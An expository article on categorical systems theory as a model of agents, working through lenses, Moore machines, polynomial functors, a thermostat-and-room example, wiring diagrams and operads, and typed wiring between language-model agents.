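# Polynomial Functors, Lenses and Categorical Systems Theory as Models of Agents

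## Agents as open systems, and the few concepts needed

Categorical systems theory is a branch of applied mathematics that studies complex systems through the ways their parts connect. It is based on category theory, an area of algebra concerned with composition, which means joining the end of one process to the beginning of another. The field covers electrical circuits, models of epidemics, databases, neural networks and games. Several of its mathematicians, including David Spivak, David Jaz Myers, Jules Hedges and Matteo Capucci, have also developed accounts of agents, which take in information about their surroundings and act on them. This work often uses two structures, lenses and polynomial functors. A lens is a two-way process in which something goes out and something else comes back. A polynomial functor describes the outputs a system can show and the inputs it can accept at each one.

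Textbooks usually draw an agent and its environment as two boxes with two arrows between them. The agent sends actions to the environment, and the environment sends observations back. Spivak (2019), in *Lenses*, turned this picture into four functions. Let S be the set of states the agent can be in, E the set of states of the environment, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Then:

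- S → A: the agent's state fixes its action.
- S × O → S: the agent's state and the observation it receives fix its next state. (S × O is the set of all pairs of a state and an observation.)
- E → O: the environment's state fixes the observation.
- E × A → E: the environment's state and the agent's action fix the environment's next state.

The agent's two functions have the same form as the environment's, with actions and observations swapped, which is one reason to want the same mathematics for both. Another is that the same things can be grouped into agents and environments in different ways. A company is an agent in a market, and it consists of people who are agents too. The environment of a trading program contains other trading programs. A modeller may count a robot's battery as part of the robot in one model and as part of its surroundings in another. Each regrouping needs a new model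 if agents and environments are different kinds of object. But if they are the same kind, and joining two of them gives a third, anything proved about that kind applies at every level.

Working out facts about the whole from facts about the parts is also practical, because ten machines with ten states each have ten billion joint states. A more ambitious hope is that mathematics of this kind would suit embedded agents, which are parts of the environment they act on and have no boundary given in advance.

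### Composition

A category consists of objects, arrows between objects, and a rule for composing arrows. If f goes from A to B and g goes from B to C, the composite g∘f goes from A to C. Grouping a chain of arrows differently does not change the composite. Every object has an identity arrow, and composing any arrow with an identity leaves that arrow unchanged. Sets and functions form a category.

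Requiring every arrow to have a declared start and end can rule out meaningless composites. The Topos Institute's *Categorical systems theory* (2021), a blog post by Myers, illustrates this with the function 1/(1 − x²). Composing it with the constant 1 gives 1/0, which is undefined. Declaring that the function accepts every number except 1 and −1 prevents this composite. Arrows need not be functions. A circuit with three loose wires on its left and two on its right can be an arrow from "three wires" to "two wires", and it composes with any circuit that has two loose wires on its left.

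A functor R maps one category to another and preserves composition, meaning that R(g∘f) = R(g)∘R(f). For example, sending each chain of resistors joined end to end to its total resistance is a functor, because joining two chains corresponds to adding their resistances. This lets an engineer ignore the inside of each chain and keep one number. The blog post describes a more general version by John Baez and Brendan Fong, which sends a whole circuit to the relation between the voltages and currents at its terminals.

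Besides end-to-end composition, most categories of interest have a way to place things side by side, called the monoidal or parallel product. For functions, the product of f and g sends the pair (s, t) to (f(s), g(t)). Similarly, the product of two machines in *Polynomial Functors* (Niu and Spivak, 2023) stores both states, shows both outputs and takes one input for each machine, and neither machine affects the other.

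A property is compositional when its value for a composite follows from its values for the parts and the way they are joined. Total resistance is compositional for resistors connected in a chain. The number of states is compositional for machines placed side by side, since the numbers multiply.

### Machines with a readout and an update

A closed dynamical system is a set of states with a rule that takes each state to the next. Myers (2020), in *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)*, points out that this suits only sciences that can isolate what they study, and that a cell removed from everything beyond its walls will die. An open system can connect to other systems through an interface, which consists of the outputs it shows and the inputs it accepts. The guiding principle in the Topos Institute post is that systems should interact only through their interfaces.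 This principle is familiar from programming, but it is a strong assumption about physical agents, since heat, damage and tampering reach a machine through channels that no designer listed.

The simplest open system here is the Moore machine, which Edward Moore described in 1956. It has a set S of states, a set I of inputs, a set O of outputs and two functions:

r: S → O (the readout)

u: S × I → S (the update)

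One example is a counter that tracks only whether a number is even or odd. Its sets of states, inputs and outputs are all {0, 1}, the readout is r(s) = s, and the update is u(s, i) = s + i, with 1 + 1 = 0. Input 1 flips the state, and input 0 leaves it unchanged.

In a Moore machine the output depends on the state alone, so an input cannot affect the output until at least the next step. Spivak (2022), in *Categorical Interaction in the Polynomial Ecosystem*, contrasts this with the Mealy machine, whose output can depend on the input of the same moment. The difference matters when two machines form a loop. If one Mealy machine copies its input, the other outputs the opposite of its input, and each takes the other's output as its input, then no pair of outputs is consistent. Two Moore machines avoid this problem because both outputs are fixed before either input arrives.

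Changing the target of the update u gives other kinds of open system. If u gives a probability distribution over next states, the result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. If u gives a rate of change, the result is a differential equation with adjustable parameters. The whole family is now called "generalised Moore machines". Capucci and Myers (2026) note in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* that it also includes processes whose state an observer sees only in part.

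### Lenses

A lens goes from one pair of sets (A, A′) to another pair (B, B′). It consists of two functions:

f: A → B

f♯: A × B′ → A′

The map f goes forward and f♯ goes back, and f♯ can use the element of A that f was applied to. An example from databases shows why it should. Let A and A′ both be the set of customer records, each with a name and a city, and let B and B′ both be the set of cities. Then f reads the city from a record, and f♯ takes a record and a new city and returns the record with its city updated. Without the old record, f♯ would lose the customer's name.

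A Moore machine is a lens whose left pair is (S, S) and whose right pair is (O, I). Its forward map is the readout and its backward map is the update. The lens describes a single step. To run the machine, we use each new state as the current state for the next step, which makes sense only because both entries of the left pair are the same set S.

Lenses compose. Given (f, f♯) from (A, A′) to (B, B′) and (g, g♯) from (B, B′) to (C, C′), the composite has these two maps:

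forward: a ↦ g(f(a))

backward: (a, c′) ↦ f♯(a, g♯(f(a), c′))

The forward maps run one after the other. In the backward direction, g♯ uses f(a) from the forward pass to turn c′ into an element of B′, and f♯ then turns that into an element of A′.

Libkind and Myers (2025) give an example small enough to compute in full in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. It places two of the even-odd counters side by side, a ones counter with state s₁ and a twos counter with state s₂. Together they form a lens from (S, S), where S is the set of pairs (s₁, s₂), to a pair of outputs (o₁, o₂) and a pair of inputs (i₁, i₂). A second lens connects the counters. Its forward map swaps the outputs, (o₁, o₂) ↦ (o₂, o₁), so that the display reads like a binary number. Its backward map takes a single outside input a and returns (a, o₁), so the ones counter receives the outside input and the twos counter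 receives the output of the ones counter.

Suppose the state is (1, 0) and a = 1. The readout gives (1, 0). The backward map of the connecting lens gives the inputs (1, 1). Both counters flip, so the next state is (0, 1), and the display goes from 01 to 10 (one to two in binary). The same calculation for every state and input gives this table.

| State (s₁, s₂) | Display | Next state if a = 1 | Next state if a = 0 |
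|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 00 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 01 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 10 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 11 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Libkind and Myers call the result a counter modulo 4, and with a = 1 it does run through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. With a = 0, however, it wrongly jumps from 1 to 3 and then back to 1, because the twos counter keeps receiving the 1 that the ones counter outputs. A different backward map, which returns (a, a·o₁), fixes this, since the twos counter then advances only when there is a carry. That map multiplies two signals, which a plain wire cannot do, so lenses allow more ways of connecting machines than diagrams of boxes and wires do.

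The faulty version shows a property that is not compositional. Each counter alone stays in the same state as long as its input is 0, but the pair does not. If both counters are replaced by a one-state machine that always outputs 0, each part still stays put on input 0, and so does the pair. The parts have the same property in both cases and the connecting lens is the same, yet the wholes behave differently. A theorem about the whole therefore needs more information about the parts than whether each stays put on input 0.

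Composition by lenses also puts the agent and the environment back together. Spivak places the two side by side, which gives a machine with outputs A × O and inputs O × A. He then composes it with a lens to the pair (1, 1), where 1 is a set with a single element. The forward map of that lens discards everything, and its backward map hands the observation to the agent and the action to the environment. If the agent has readout r and update u, and the environment has r′ and u′, the composite is one function on joint states:

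(s, e) ↦ (u(s, r′(e)), u′(e, r(s)))

The result is a closed system, with nothing left over for an outsider to see or do.

The same operation works for differential equations. Myers takes a model of a rabbit population, with the rate at which rabbits are eaten as an input, and a model of a fox population, with the rate at which foxes breed as an input. Making each rate proportional to the size of the other population gives the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of predator and prey.

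### Where the tools came from

The idea of treating animals and machines as one kind of thing comes from cybernetics. Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) dealt with feedback and control in both. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) has a chapter on the "machine with input", which couples two machines by letting the state of one set the input of the other. This is very nearly composition with a connecting lens, without the algebra. The field did not last in that form. The CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* attributes this to over-claiming in the 1960s and 1970s, and proposes reviving the subject as the control theory of complex systems, with category theory added.

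Control theorists and computer scientists continued to develop the mathematics separately. Jan Willems described a system by the set of trajectories its variables can follow, and joined systems by making them share variables, with no division into inputs and outputs. Jan Rutten's work on universal coalgebra, from 2000, defined many kinds of state machine as a set S with a map from S to some structure built from S. For a Moore machine, the map sends a state to its output and a table of next states, one for each input. According to Libkind and Myers, the coalgebra tradition concentrated on maps between systems, such as simulations, and much less on joining systems.

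Spivak's wiring diagrams, from 2013, specify how boxes connect inside a larger box. He had used them to describe machines for years before he learned about lenses, which programmers and database researchers had developed for their own purposes. In 2016 Hedges, with Neil Ghani and others, introduced open games, in which players' choices run forward and payoffs run back. By 2022 Spivak listed functional programming, dynamical systems, deep learning, games and databases as areas where the same two-way pattern had appeared.

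Myers' systems theory, set out in the 2020 abstract and a 2021 book draft, brings these strands together. Here, a systems theory is a choice of what counts as a system, an interface, an interaction and a map between systems. In *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, Capucci (2025) credits Myers' theory with distilling four older literatures, including coalgebra and wiring diagrams. Lenses are still the patterns by which systems compose in *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026).

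### Four questions for each case

Capucci's slides on cybernetic systems list three questions about such a system: what it is made of, what its interface is, and how observations of its parts relate to observations of the whole. These questions are enough for a pump or a power grid. An agent also has aims, and its boundary is often unclear, so the test for each case below has four parts.

1. What is the interface? A model has to list the outputs and inputs, and any influence that is missing from the list is missing from the model.

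2. What composes exactly? The update rule of a composite always follows from the parts and the lens that connects them. Behaviour over time is harder. Capucci distinguishes two ways for it to fail: the whole may have behaviours that no combination of the parts' behaviours accounts for, or combinations that differ in the parts may become one and the same behaviour of the whole.

3. Where does the goal come from? Nothing in r or u mentions one. Myers notes that in a Markov decision process the update often returns an expected reward along with the next state. In that case the modeller has written the goal in, and the mathematics only carries it along. A model from which the goal could be derived would be worth more.

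4. Who draws the agent's boundary? Any function on a set of pairs X × Y can be read as two Moore machines in a loop, each showing its whole state to the other. The equations of a closed system therefore do not settle which part of it is the agent. With its input held at 1, the four-state counter is a closed system, and its states split into two two-valued parts in three different ways, all of them valid as mathematics. Choosing among them takes some further reason, and the cases differ a good deal in whether they supply one.

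## A thermostat and its room as polynomial coalgebras

A simple thermostat shows one of two outputs, on or off, and accepts one of three readings: cold, ok or hot. Polynomial notation writes this interface as a single expression, with the outputs as the coefficient and the inputs as the exponent:

{on, off}y^{cold, ok, hot}

The thermostat's polynomial is {on, off}y^{cold, ok, hot}, or 2y³ if we keep only the number of elements in each set. The room's inputs and outputs are the reverse. It takes on or off as input and outputs cold, ok or hot, so its polynomial is {cold, ok, hot}y^{on, off}, or 3y².

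### Interfaces as polynomials

A polynomial functor p is a sum of powers of one variable y, in which the exponents are sets. Each term y^{p[i]} stands for one output i, which Niu and Spivak call a position. The elements of p[i], which they call directions, are the inputs that the system accepts while it shows i. For example, 2y³ means y³ + y³, with one term for the output "on" and one for "off", and the system accepts three inputs in each case.

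The terms can have different exponents, as in the textbook's example of a coin jar with a slot. The jar accepts a penny, a nickel, a dime or a quarter while the slot is open and nothing while it is closed, so the jar's interface is y⁴ + y⁰, or y⁴ + 1.

p is called a functor because it also turns sets into sets. Replacing y with a set X gives a set p(X), whose elements are pairs of a position i and a function from p[i] to X. When the sets are finite, substituting the size of X for y gives the size of p(X). For example, y² + 2y + 1 turns a set of two elements into a set of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 elements.

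A map from p to q has two parts. The forward part sends each position i of p to a position of q. The backward part takes each direction of q at that position to a direction of p at i. When the set of possible inputs is the same for every output, these maps are the lenses of the previous section. A lens from (A, A′) to (B, B′) is then a map from Ay^{A′} to By^{B′}.

The coin jar is an example of the general version. Its owner may be needy, greedy or content, and has different options in each mood. In Niu and Spivak's map from owner to jar, the forward part opens the jar if the owner is needy or greedy and closes it if the owner is content. The backward part turns coins into actions, so that a needy owner spends a penny and saves anything larger. If the owner is content, the backward part specifies nothing, because no coin can enter the closed jar.

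There is no map from p to q if p has a position with no directions and every position of q has at least one. Such a map would have to send directions of q to directions at the empty position of p, and there are none. For example, there is no map from the coin jar y⁴ + 1 to y³.

The table shows the four main ways to combine two polynomials, applied to the thermostat's interface p = 2y³ and the room's interface q = 3y².

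| Operation | Result | What the combined interface does |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, p + q | 2y³ + 3y² | Shows an output of one of the two and accepts that one's inputs |
| Product, p × q | 6y⁵ | Shows an output of each and accepts an input for either one |
| Parallel product, p ⊗ q | 6y⁶ | Shows an output of each and accepts an input for each |
| Composition product, p ◁ q | 54y⁶ | Goes through one round of p and then one round of q |

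The product of two polynomials adds exponents, so 3 and 2 give 5, while the parallel product multiplies them to give 6. The product suits one machine with two control panels, such as a thermostat with a wall dial and a phone app, where both panels show the state and either can change it.

The composition product substitutes q for y in p, which gives 2(3y²)³ = 54y⁶. Each position consists of a position of p and a plan for which position of q to show after each of the three possible readings, so there are 2 × 3³ = 54 positions. A direction is an input to p followed by an input to q. Niu and Spivak compare this to cascading menus, in which a choice on the first menu opens the second. The order matters, because q ◁ p is 3(2y³)² = 12y⁶.

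### Two machines and the map that joins them

A coalgebra for p is a set S of states with a function from S to p(S), which gives each state its output and its table of next states. The thermostat has two states:

- on: shows on; cold → on, ok → on, hot → off
- off: shows off; cold → on, ok → off, hot → off

Only cold can switch the heater on, and only hot can switch it off. The room's states are the integers, read as temperatures:

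- n: shows cold if n is 18 or less, hot if n is 22 or more, and ok otherwise; on → n + 1, off → n − 1

As in the previous section, a machine with inputs A and outputs B is also a map, here from Sy^S to By^A. In *Poly*, Spivak (2020) prefers this form to the coalgebra because machines, interfaces and connections are then all in one category.

Side by side, the thermostat and the room have the interface p ⊗ q = 6y⁶. A map from p ⊗ q to y, the interface with one position and one direction, closes them off, as the lens to (1, 1) did for the agent and its environment. For each heater output h and room reading c, its backward part picks an input for the thermostat and an input for the room. The ordinary connection is

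(h, c) ↦ (c, h)

It is one of 6⁶ = 46,656 possible maps. Composing it with the two machines gives a closed system. The run below starts from a cold room with the heater on.

| Step | Heater | Temperature | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | 18 | cold |
| 1 | on | 19 | ok |
| 2 | on | 20 | ok |
| 3 | on | 21 | ok |
| 4 | on | 22 | hot |
| 5 | off | 23 | hot |
| 6 | off | 22 | hot |
| 7 | off | 21 | ok |
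| 8 | off | 20 | ok |
| 9 | off | 19 | ok |
| 10 | off | 18 | cold |
| 11 | on | 17 | cold |
| 12 | on | 18 | cold |

The state at step 12 is the same as at step 0, so the pair repeats every 12 steps. The temperature overshoots both thresholds by one degree. At step 4 the room shows hot while the heater still shows on. Both machines update at once, so the room warms once more as the thermostat switches off.

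Every other starting state leads into the same cycle. If the heater is on and the temperature is 22 or below, the room warms until it reaches 22 with the heater on, which is step 4. If the heater is off and the temperature is 18 or above, the room cools until the system reaches step 10. If the room is above 22 with the heater on, or below 18 with it off, the thermostat switches after one step. Neither machine cycles this way alone. With a constant input, the thermostat settles into one state, and the room's temperature rises or falls for ever.

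The result also depends on the joining map. If a crossed wire swaps cold and hot on the way to the thermostat, then from the same start the heater goes off after one step and never comes back on, and the temperature falls without limit. A good wire and a thermostat with its cold and hot entries swapped would produce exactly the same closed system, so we can't tell from the joint behaviour whether the fault is in the machine or the connection.

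The boundary of the thermostat can also be moved. The thresholds 18 and 22 appear in the room's readout, although a real thermostat has its sensor inside the box on the wall. We can move the sensor into the thermostat by letting the room show its temperature n directly and composing the thermostat with a map from {on, off}y^{cold, ok, hot} to {on, off}y^ℤ, where ℤ is the set of integers. The backward part of this map turns a temperature into one of the three readings. Niu and Spivak call such a map a wrapper because it puts a new interface around an existing machine. The new thermostat and room go through the same 12 steps as before, so the equations of the pair give no reason to prefer either boundary, though a modeller who wants to move the thermostat to another building has a reason to put the sensor inside it.

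### A machine that stops accepting input

All the positions in this example accept the same inputs, so the older lenses would also have worked. Polynomials are needed when the inputs vary from position to position. Suppose the thermostat has a fuse that blows after four hot readings in a row. It now has six states: on, blown, and four versions of off that record how many hot readings in a row it has just received, from 0 to 3. Its interface is 2y³ + 1, where the 1 is the position blown, which has no directions.

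In the cycle above, the room shows hot only three times in a row, at steps 4, 5 and 6, so the fuse doesn't blow. If we start instead at 25 degrees with the heater off and the count at 0, the fourth hot reading comes at 22 degrees, and the fuse blows as the room cools to 21.

The parallel product of the thermostat's interface, 2y³ + 1, and the room's, 3y², is 6y⁶ + 3. Its last three positions have no directions, because the thermostat has zero inputs there and the product multiplies that by the room's two. The room therefore stops when the thermostat does, and there is no map from this interface to y. There is a map to y + 1, the interface of a system that runs until it halts. Niu and Spivak also use y + 1 for two bodies that attract each other and stop when they collide.

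A room should keep cooling when a fuse blows, so the better model gives the blown position one direction instead of none. The interface becomes 2y³ + y, and the joining map can send the room the input for a heater that is off. Changing the exponent from 0 to 1 lets everything connected to the machine keep running after the fuse blows, although the machine no longer responds to its surroundings.

Letting the available inputs vary can also remove cases that would otherwise need a made-up rule. Niu and Spivak describe a robot on a 7 × 7 grid that has nine possible moves in the middle and four in a corner, counting staying still. No command can send it off the edge, so the update rule doesn't have to cover that case. The same freedom lets a system's output determine which other systems it is connected to, which was Spivak's main purpose in the 2020 paper.

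The available inputs may depend on the output but not directly on the hidden state. Niu and Spivak defend this rule by arguing that an outsider would notice if the available options changed, so the output must have changed as well. The argument works if the output includes everything an outsider can perceive. But a locked door can look exactly like an unlocked one until a visitor pushes it. To model this, "push" has to be an input in both cases, with no effect when the door is locked.

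### When two machines count as the same

The behaviour tree of the state on is an infinite tree that records what a thermostat starting in that state would show after every possible sequence of readings. Its root is the output of on. Each node has one branch for each of the three readings, and each branch leads to the thermostat's next output after that reading. The tree therefore has 3 branches after one step, 9 after two and 27 after three.

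The trees for a given interface p are the states of a machine. Its output is the label at the root of the current tree, and each input moves it to the subtree at the end of the matching branch. This machine is the terminal coalgebra for p, meaning that every machine with interface p has exactly one map into it that respects outputs and updates. The map is unique because a state's output fixes the root of its tree, the outputs of its next states fix the first level, and so on. Two states have the same tree exactly when no sequence of inputs makes them show different outputs.

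By this standard, a thermostat that keeps a hidden count of how often it has switched is the same as the two-state thermostat, although it has infinitely many states. In the room, however, every temperature has its own tree. For example, temperatures of 30 and 31 both read hot, but after nine steps with the heater off, the first reads ok and the second still reads hot. No machine with finitely many states can therefore behave exactly like this room.

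Having the same tree is a stricter condition than behaving alike in one environment, because a single environment tests only one path through the tree. The thermostat with a fuse and the plain one have different trees, since their outputs differ after four hot readings in a row. (This comparison treats the plain thermostat as a machine that could show blown but never does.) But if each is joined to the room at 18 degrees with the heater on, the two runs agree forever.

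### Running a machine for many steps

A map from Sy^S to p describes one step. The composition product p ◁ p is the interface for two steps, which for the thermostat is 2(2y³)³ = 16y⁹. It consists of the present output and the output that would follow each reading, and it accepts two readings in succession. Using the machine twice gives a map from Sy^S ◁ Sy^S to p ◁ p. Starting the machine from a single state also requires a map δ from Sy^S to Sy^S ◁ Sy^S.

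Without δ, something that seems obvious is absent from the mathematics. The polynomial 2y² has two positions with two directions each, and nothing in it says that the direction named "on" leads to the position named "on". Niu and Spivak show that other ways of matching directions to positions give false predictions about the second step. The map δ supplies the correct match, and it also says which single direction has the same effect as two in succession. A second map ε, from Sy^S to y, picks out the direction at each position that stays put. Together they must satisfy two laws:

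- Staying put before or after a transition leaves the transition unchanged.
- Three transitions in a row give the same result whichever two are combined first.

A polynomial with such a pair of maps is a comonoid for ◁. The comonoid laws ensure there is only one way to run a machine n steps at a time. Niu and Spivak apply this to a machine that outputs the decimal digits of 1/7 with a zero before each: 0, 1, 0, 4, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0, 5, 0, 7. Running it two steps at a time and keeping the second output of each pair leaves 1, 4, 2, 8, 5, 7.

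Danel Ahman and Tarmo Uustalu proved in 2016 that the comonoids for ◁ are exactly the categories, and Spivak's paper relies heavily on this theorem. The positions are the objects, and the directions at a position are the arrows that start there. The map ε gives the identity arrows, while δ gives the composites and the object where each arrow ends. The comonoid laws then become the laws of a category, so the two rules for running a machine are the axioms of category theory in another form.

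For Sy^S, the category has exactly one arrow from each state to every state, so a run from on to off is the same arrow whether it takes one step or a thousand. Spivak concludes that ordinary coalgebras record only where their history ends, and he allows any category to serve as the states of a machine. If the arrows are paths through a network, for instance, the state system records the whole route.

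Categories can also make some changes impossible. The polynomial y² + y is the carrier of a category with two objects and one non-identity arrow, which goes from one object to the other. If that arrow goes from an intact fuse to a blown one, no arrow leads back, so no machine built on this category can repair the fuse. In the six-state thermostat above, only the update rule prevents repair, and a different rule on the same states could allow it. Niu and Spivak count the ability to rule out changes as an advantage over Sy^S, which has exactly one way to get from any state to any other, because they regard that as an abstraction.

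Likewise, the behaviour trees for each interface p are the objects of a category whose arrows are finite paths up from the root. Each path is a history of inputs and ends at the tree of everything that could still happen after those inputs.

### Chance, cost and aims

A coalgebra gives one next state for each input, so it cannot model a heater that fails to light one time in ten. St. Clere Smithe's early draft *Some Notions of (Open) Dynamical System on Polynomial Interfaces* (2021) adds chance through a separate source of noise, a closed system with a probability distribution over its states that stays unchanged as the system runs. A random system is then an ordinary machine whose every state includes a state of the noise source, and this part must follow the source's own rule whatever the inputs.

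For the room, a state of the source can be an infinite sequence of random draws, each equal to 1 with probability 9/10 and to 0 otherwise. The source discards the first draw at each step. The room's state is a temperature together with such a sequence, and while the heater is on, the temperature rises by the first draw. Averaging over the sequences gives a Markov chain, a process in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next state. St. Clere Smithe notes that in discrete time, closed random systems with independent noise correspond to Markov chains. When connected to the thermostat, the unreliable room still settles between 17 and 23 degrees, but its cycles now vary in length. The draft also covers continuous time, which the step-by-step coalgebra does not.

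Costs and rewards can be modeled as extra inputs. An exercise in Niu and Spivak's book attaches a real number, the reward, to each command that the grid robot receives, and has the robot store the list of rewards so far. A later exercise shows that this machine is the parallel product of the original robot and a second machine that only stores the list. The rewards therefore don't affect where the robot goes unless someone adds a rule that makes the choice of moves depend on them.

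The thermostat's aim is harder to find in the model. There are 256 machines with two states and the interface 2y³, because each state can have any of 2 × 2³ = 16 combinations of an output and a transition table. One of them always outputs "on", and another heats a hot room and lets a cold one cool. The theory treats them all alike, and an observer who calls the ordinary one a working thermostat is making a judgement about what it is for. The closest thing to a target in the equations is the pair of thresholds, 18 and 22, which are part of the room in the first version of the model.

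## A team of software agents joined by a wiring diagram

The thermostat and its room formed a closed system, but a team of software agents usually has an external interface, because somebody outside gives it work and collects the result. For example, a team might consist of a writer, which turns a task and a reviewer's verdict into a draft, and a reviewer, which turns a draft into a verdict. Both sit inside a larger box that accepts a task and outputs a draft.

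Write T for the set of tasks, D for the drafts and V for the verdicts. The writer's interface is then Dy^{T×V}, the reviewer's is Vy^D, and the larger box has the interface Dy^T. Four wires join them:

- The outside task goes to the writer.
- The reviewer's verdict goes to the writer.
- The writer's draft goes to the reviewer.
- The writer's draft also goes to the output of the larger box.

A wiring diagram is such a picture together with the lens it stands for. Here the lens goes from (D × V, T × V × D) to (D, T):

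forward: (d, v) ↦ d

backward: ((d, v), t) ↦ (t, v, d)

The forward map shows the draft and hides the verdict. The backward map hands t and v to the writer and d to the reviewer. Let the writer have states w, readout r and update u, and let the reviewer have states s, readout r′ and update u′. Composing the lens with the two machines gives a single machine whose states are pairs (w, s):

readout: (w, s) ↦ r(w)

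update: ((w, s), t) ↦ (u(w, t, r′(s)), u′(s, r(w)))

In a toy version, a draft is a number of pages x, a task is a number of pages t to add, and the verdict v is the number of pages by which the draft exceeds ten. The writer adds t pages and cuts v, so the joint update sends (x, v) to (x + t − v, x − 10). Suppose the draft starts at ten pages, and the client asks for three more at step 0 and nothing after that.

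| Step | Task | Draft | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | −3 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | −3 |
| 7 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

Step 7 repeats step 1, so the length swings between 7 and 13 pages forever. Each verdict is correct for the draft the reviewer read, and the writer follows it, but it arrives one step late, so the writer cuts the same three pages twice. With the same wiring, a writer that applied only half of each verdict would settle at ten pages. The goal appears in these equations only as the number 10 in the reviewer's update.

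### Nesting the team in a larger diagram

We now add a tester, which reads the client's request and the current draft and produces the team's next task. Let C be the set of requests, and let the tester have states q, readout r″ and update u″. Its interface is Ty^{C×D}. A new outer box accepts a request and shows a draft.

We can build this system by keeping the writer and reviewer in their box and joining that box to the tester. The team receives the task r″(q), and the tester receives the request c and the draft r(w). Putting these into the team's joint update gives

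((w, s, q), c) ↦ (u(w, r″(q), r′(s)), u′(s, r(w)), u″(q, c, r(w)))

Or we can erase the team's box first and connect the wires that met at its edge. This leaves one diagram with three machines in it, whose lens has these maps:

forward: (d, v, t) ↦ d

backward: ((d, v, t), c) ↦ (t, v, d, c, d)

The writer takes the first two entries on the right, the reviewer takes the third, and the tester takes the last two. Substituting the three readouts for d, v and t gives the same update as before. Grouping the reviewer and tester into a quality department, then joining the department to the writer, also gives this update. As with the thermostat's sensor, the equations give no reason to prefer either grouping.

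### The operad and its algebras

Spivak (2013), in *The operad of wiring diagrams*, gave the general form of this check. An operad consists of:

- a collection of objects, which here are boxes;
- for each list of objects x₁, …, xₙ and each object y, a set of operations from the list to y, which here are the diagrams that place boxes x₁, …, xₙ inside a box y;
- an identity operation for each object;
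- a rule that plugs operations into the inputs of another operation and returns a single operation.

Plugging in identities must change nothing, and the order of plugging must not affect the result. Spivak summarizes the definition with the slogan "a wiring diagram of wiring diagrams is a wiring diagram". A category is the special case in which every operation has exactly one input.

Spivak was motivated by Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as a society of agencies, each made of smaller ones that are not themselves intelligent. The wires in his 2013 paper have no direction, and the boxes hold relations, such as "all pairs of integers whose product is 9". Joining the boxes builds a database query.

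An operad contains only the diagrams, and an algebra over it supplies the things that go in the boxes. The algebra assigns a set to each object and a function to each operation, so that the function for a nested diagram is the composite of the functions for its parts. For the team, it assigns to each box the set of all machines with that interface, and to the writer–reviewer diagram the function that takes a writer and a reviewer and returns the joint machine. The same operad can have many algebras.

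Vagner, Spivak and Lerman (2014), in *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams*, used wiring diagrams to combine open systems of differential equations. Each box has typed input and output ports, and a diagram connects every input of an inner box and every output of the outer box to the port that supplies its value. They proved that these diagrams compose associatively and that open systems of differential equations form an algebra over them. Their formula for two systems in a loop has the same form as the writer–reviewer update, but it gives rates of change instead of next states.

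One of their examples has two tanks of salt water, holding 30 and 20 gallons. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the ounces of salt in the tanks, and Q₁′ and Q₂′ their rates of change per minute. Each tank on its own is an open system:

tank 1: Q₁′ = −0.1Q₁ + a + b, with output 0.1Q₁

tank 2: Q₂′ = −0.2Q₂ + c + e, with outputs 0.125Q₂ and 0.075Q₂

The diagram sends tank 1's output to the input e, and tank 2's second output to the input b. It leaves a and c open to the outside, where pipes deliver 1.5 and 3 ounces a minute. The result is

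Q₁′ = −0.1Q₁ + 0.075Q₂ + 1.5

Q₂′ = 0.1Q₁ − 0.2Q₂ + 3

Textbooks usually give the last two equations directly. Vagner and colleagues wanted to make the hidden step explicit, since a tank's own equation should not depend on what its pipes lead to. In a follow-up, *An algebra of open continuous time dynamical systems and networks*, Lerman and Spivak (2016) added maps between open systems to the framework.

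The 2014 definition requires each output port to feed exactly one place. This suits pipes, and tank 2 has a separate output port for each of its two pipes. Under this rule, a writer would need two ports showing the same draft. The lens above is less strict because its maps can use d any number of times.

Copying needs care when the agents behave randomly, as language models usually do. If the readout sampled a new draft each time something read it, the reviewer and the client could receive different drafts, and the result could depend on whether the sampling came before or after the copying. We can avoid this by sampling during the update. The model writes a draft, the state stores it, and the readout returns the stored text. The joint update then gives a probability distribution over joint states, and the nesting check works as before.

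The diagrams described so far stay fixed while the agents work. The Topos Institute's *Neural wiring diagrams for message passing in multiscale organizations* (2024) describes a manager as an operation in an operad rather than a box. The manager receives a task, sets subtasks for its subordinates, uses their results to choose further subtasks, and may plan differently the next time.

### Typed wires between language models

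*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists ways language-model agents fit poorly with the older mathematics of message passing. Their outputs are random samples, their messages are plain text with no formal type, and meanings can drift over several rounds with no obvious error at any step. Recent work on typed wires mostly addresses the lack of types.

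*A Typed Language for Agent Coordination* (Waites, 2026) presents a programming language called plumbing, with a working compiler. Each channel carries a stream of values of one type. The built-in operations copy a stream, discard it, merge two streams, or wait for one value from each of two streams and pair them. The compiler checks that the types match at every join before the program makes any paid calls to a model.

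Waites's first example is close to the writer and reviewer. A composer drafts a cover letter from a CV and a job advert, a checker looks for claims that the CV doesn't support, and a critic scores how persuasive the letter is. The composer gets the letter back if the checker rejects it or the critic scores it below 85. The critic should judge the letter without seeing the CV, and no wire carries the CV to it. Waites points out that this restriction follows from the types, not from an instruction in a prompt.

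The guarantee covers the wires, but not the contents of the text they carry. The checker's verdict includes a free-text commentary, which goes to the critic and could quote the CV. The CV and the letter also have the same type, a stream of text, so the program would still compile if a programmer sent the CV to the checker where the letter should go.

These agents also differ from Moore machines in that they wait for messages instead of stepping together, so the composer gets feedback on its latest draft before it writes another. In the page-length example, this would prevent the double cut, and the draft would go from 13 pages to 10 and stay there. Both cases use the same diagram of boxes and wires but fill it in with different algebras. In another of Waites' programs, a judge lowers the randomness of two debating agents as they approach agreement. This program also type-checks, but Waites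 leaves open whether the debate would converge.

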